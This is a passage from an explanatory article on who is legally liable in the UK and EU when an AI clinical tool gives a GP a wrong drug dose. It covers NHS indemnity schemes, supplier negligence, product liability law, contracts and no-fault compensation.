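The position is less clear if the supplier also took reasonable care. In the leading case, *Woodland* (2013), a child suffered a brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor, and the Supreme Court held that the education authority would be liable for any negligence by the contractor. If a carefully built tool gives one wrong answer, there may be no negligence for which the trust could be liable. Mishcon de Reya read the taskforce's view more broadly, and a court will have to decide how far the duty extends.

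The state usually pays, whichever route a claim takes. NHS Resolution runs the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts, under which it handles claims and pays the costs, while the NHS body remains the legal defendant. Members with fewer and cheaper claims contribute less to the scheme. NHS Resolution also runs a scheme that covers GPs and their staff in England (NHS Resolution's *Clinical Negligence Scheme for General Practice frequently asked questions*). Wales has its own arrangements.

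On the day the National Commission reported, NHS Resolution published guidance confirming that its schemes cover care involving AI, including pilots. They also cover staff who use AI in ways their employer has not approved, as long as they are treating NHS patients in the course of their job. If the GP had put the apixaban question to a private ChatGPT account, the scheme could still pay the woman. This protects patients, but it leaves doctors with no insurance reason to prefer the approved tool. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

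### The supplier

The woman could also sue the supplier for negligence, but she would first have to show that it owed her a duty of care. The taskforce thinks the developer of an application may owe patients this duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be hard for clinicians to detect, and would cause harm. Its example is software that reads scans, but the eGFR error fits the description closely. Published experiments on automation bias would help her case, because they make it harder for a supplier to claim it expected the GP to catch the mistake.

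A supplier that issues updates to reduce known risks is also more likely to owe a duty. A&O Shearman point out that this seems to penalise diligence, but they think suppliers have little incentive to withhold updates, because doing so would make them more likely to face a claim and to lose it. A clinical information tool also has to change whenever NICE changes its guidance, so a supplier can hardly avoid issuing updates.

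She would then have to prove that the supplier was careless, which should not be difficult if it never tested questions about patients near the dosing threshold. The supplier has a reasonable defence if it ran thousands of well-chosen questions and still missed a rare failure. Mandagere reports that a claim may not succeed when a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict.

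The company that made the underlying LLM is a less likely defendant. The taskforce doubts that it would owe a duty for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses of a general-purpose model. But everybody in the industry now knows that doctors ask these models medical questions, so it is becoming harder to argue that this use is unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input. That argument for liability is fairly weak when a tool gives an answer to a GP, who then decides.

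The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for injuries from defective products without the patient having to prove carelessness. But the Act defines a product as goods, and software may not qualify. Outer Temple Chambers trace the traditional view to *St Albans v International Computers*, under which software counts as goods only when it comes on something physical, such as a disk. They consider this view increasingly out of date and cite a European ruling, *The Software Incubator*, although that case was about commercial agents. The taskforce keeps to the traditional view. The Act would therefore probably cover a scanner with built-in AI but not a tool that a GP opens in a browser.

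The Law Commission is reviewing the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The review's terms of reference describe the framework as "no longer fit for purpose", according to LexisNexis' *Law Commission ToR for UK CPA 1987 reform* (2026). The Commission planned to consult in the second half of 2026, and recommendations and legislation would have to follow, so a patient injured this year will have to rely on the Act as it stands.

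Even if the Act covered software, one wrong answer might not prove a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. In 2018 the High Court rejected the claims of 312 people with metal hip implants because they had not shown that the implants were less safe than that. A supplier could similarly argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect tool, and that its tool makes fewer errors than GPs do. This defence would be stronger for a tool that gave one bad answer in 10,000 than for one that regularly confused eGFR with creatinine clearance.

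### Contracts and who finally pays

A supplier cannot use a disclaimer to escape a negligence claim by an injured patient, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury that their negligence causes. Suppliers have more freedom to limit what they owe the NHS.

Suppose the trust has to pay the woman £200,000 and a judge finds the supplier 60% responsible. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, the trust can claim £120,000 from the supplier. If the trust has signed a contract that validly caps such claims at £50,000, the woman still gets £200,000, but the trust recovers only £50,000 and the NHS bears the other £150,000.

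Under the 1978 Act, a trust can claim a contribution only from someone who is liable to the patient for the same injury. If the supplier owed the patient no duty, or took reasonable care, the trust can't recover anything under the Act. It would need an indemnity in the contract, which is a promise by the supplier to repay the trust for claims that the tool causes. NHS Resolution advises NHS organisations to require adequate indemnity cover from manufacturers and to agree a clear way of recovering the money, since an indemnity from a start-up with no assets or insurance is worth very little. A GP who signs up alone for a free tool is unlikely to have negotiated these terms.

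| Who was careless | Whom the patient can probably claim from | Who finally pays |
|---|---|---|
| The GP | The GP or the practice | The NHS scheme |
| The trust, in choosing or supervising the tool | The trust | The NHS scheme |
| Only the supplier | The supplier, or the trust through its non-delegable duty | The supplier, as far as the contract and the 1978 Act allow |
| Nobody | Perhaps no one | The patient |

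The last row is the most troubling. Clyde & Co describe a clinician who reasonably relied on AI that turned out to be wrong. The claim against the clinician fails, so the patient has to claim against the developer or supplier instead. If they took reasonable care too, she may get nothing. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) raised a related concern about the draft statement, warning that injured people would have no redress if courts decided that an AI system's own learning had broken the chain of causation between a developer and the harm. The taskforce responded by comparing AI systems to children, whose independent actions do not usually break that chain.

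### The EU's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for patients to claim compensation. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, including standalone software. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) summarises the main changes. Suppliers can be liable for unsafe updates and for changes in how a system behaves after sale, and they cannot contract out of their liability. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that it caused the injury, if this is at least probable.

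The directive still requires a defect in a product, and it does not treat information as a product. The European Court of Justice had already made this distinction in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper had advised readers in a column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was injured. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the physical copy. Software that miscalculates a dose is defective, but software that accurately displays a passage from a mistaken guideline resembles the newspaper. Software that omits an exception when summarising a guideline is harder to classify, though the patient could argue that the software introduced the error.

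Northern Ireland may follow the EU on liability, as it does on medical devices. Medical Protection expect the directive to apply there from the same date, even without new domestic legislation. They may be wrong, because a directive does not normally let one private party sue another until national law implements it. If Medical Protection are right, a patient in Belfast could rely on strict liability, while a patient in Liverpool with the same injury would have to prove negligence.

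### Publishers and regulators

Sometimes the tool will correctly repeat guidance that is itself wrong. A claim against NICE would then be difficult. English courts are reluctant to hold that a public body owes individuals a duty of care just because it performed a public function badly, and NICE expects clinicians to use their own judgement. The BNF's publishers are not public bodies, so a court might be more willing to find that they owed a duty of care over a misprinted dose. If NICE or NHS England supplied its own tool, it could face the same claims as any other supplier.

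The MHRA is also fairly safe from liability. In 2002 the High Court rejected a claim that the authorities had been too slow to warn parents that aspirin could cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children. An approved body that certified a dose adviser might be more exposed, because it would have examined that product. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who passed a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger who was injured when it crashed. No approved body inspects a Class I tool, so the patient would have no certifier to sue.

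### Do clinicians take the blame for failures they could not see?

Medical Protection argue that the present law could turn doctors into "liability sinks", who absorb the blame for faults in products they do not control. In their hypothetical case, which is close to the apixaban one, a 69-year-old woman taking warfarin for atrial fibrillation has recently had a stomach upset. An AI system wrongly recommends a higher dose, her GP follows it, and a week later she needs surgery for a bleed. Medical Protection see a real risk that the GP would be held wholly liable. They add that a doctor can face a claim either for rejecting good advice or for following bad advice.

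This slightly overstates the law. A GP who could not reasonably have detected the error has not been negligent, though the GP in the warfarin case might have questioned an increase so soon after an illness that can affect the drug. The financial burden on doctors is also smaller than the phrase suggests, because the state schemes pay claims arising from NHS work in England. Medical Protection accepts that taxpayers would bear those costs and that the doctors at financial risk are in private practice. It would gain if suppliers paid more, because it indemnifies doctors for private work.

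The complaint is stronger when applied to what officials ask of clinicians. NHS Resolution advises them to always check the results of an AI process before making a clinical decision, and a patient's lawyer can quote that advice against any GP who did not. Yet in the studies that come closest to testing such checks, clinicians let through about half of the wrong answers. The advice therefore makes it easier to blame the GP but does little to prevent the error. NHS Resolution also expects patients to claim against the treating NHS organisation far more often than against developers, so even a GP who did nothing wrong may spend years giving evidence about a supplier's mistake.

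Few respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence were content with existing liability law. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) reports that 75% of patients and members of the public thought the law unfit for AI, as did about half of healthcare professionals and providers. Most industry respondents (62%) thought it worked in most cases but left gaps. Respondents disagreed about who should be liable. Some chose the professional, some the provider and some the manufacturer, and many wanted to divide liability according to what each party controls.

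### Indemnities, strict liability and no-fault compensation

Contracts can be improved without new law. NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes already told NHS organisations to set out suppliers' liability in contracts, and described the law in this area as "largely uncharted" (Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*). If contracts also recorded each side's risk controls, as the National Commission recommends, a judge could more easily divide responsibility between a trust and a supplier. A national contract with a standard indemnity would do more for small practices, which have little bargaining power.

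According to HTN, the Commission wants the health department to bring together healthcare organisations from across the UK to make sure that patients have access to redress when their care "falls below what is reasonably expected". This could make claims simpler and quicker, but because it is still a test of fault, it would not help a patient who was injured even though everybody had taken reasonable care.

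Medical Protection want Parliament to treat AI systems as products and make their suppliers strictly liable for defects. They argue that doctors would then trust the tools more and developers would have a stronger reason to make them safe. The health department welcomed the report and promised to review its recommendations, according to Pulse. Marks & Clerk's *Doctors bots and the buck* cautions against putting all the blame on the manufacturer and notes the taskforce's point that negligence can adapt to the facts of each case. Strict liability could also raise prices or lead suppliers to leave, as OpenEvidence did over other rules. Even so, there is a good case for strict liability here, because the supplier is better placed than the GP or the patient to find the eGFR error, fix it for everyone and insure against the next one.

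A white paper by Medical Protection's foundation, the University of York and others recommends that, until the law changes, AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations. That would make it clearer that the decision was the GP's own. But such a tool would be more likely to fall outside device regulation, and the GP would have to work out the dose alone. This change could reduce disputes about liability without making the patient safer.

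No-fault compensation would most directly help patients who are harmed when nobody is legally at fault. New Zealand has had such a system since 1974. People injured by treatment claim from a public fund without proving negligence, and in return they generally cannot sue for compensation. A British scheme for AI could work the same way, funded by a levy on suppliers.

Under such a scheme, the woman would not have to argue that her GP was careless, but those running it would still have to decide whether the tool caused her bleed. In the earlier national example, two or three patients a year bleed after taking double the dose because of a wrong answer. The scheme could simply pay them all £200,000 each, which would cost about £500,000 a year for this one hazard.

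A no-fault scheme only for AI is harder to justify. If one GP takes the wrong dose from an AI tool, another misreads the BNF, and their patients suffer the same injury, only the first GP's patient could claim without proving fault. Covering every treatment injury would remove that unfairness, but it would replace much of clinical negligence law. Suppliers whose tools injure more patients would also need to pay a higher levy. If the levy were flat and patients could not sue, a supplier would save nothing on compensation by fixing the eGFR error.
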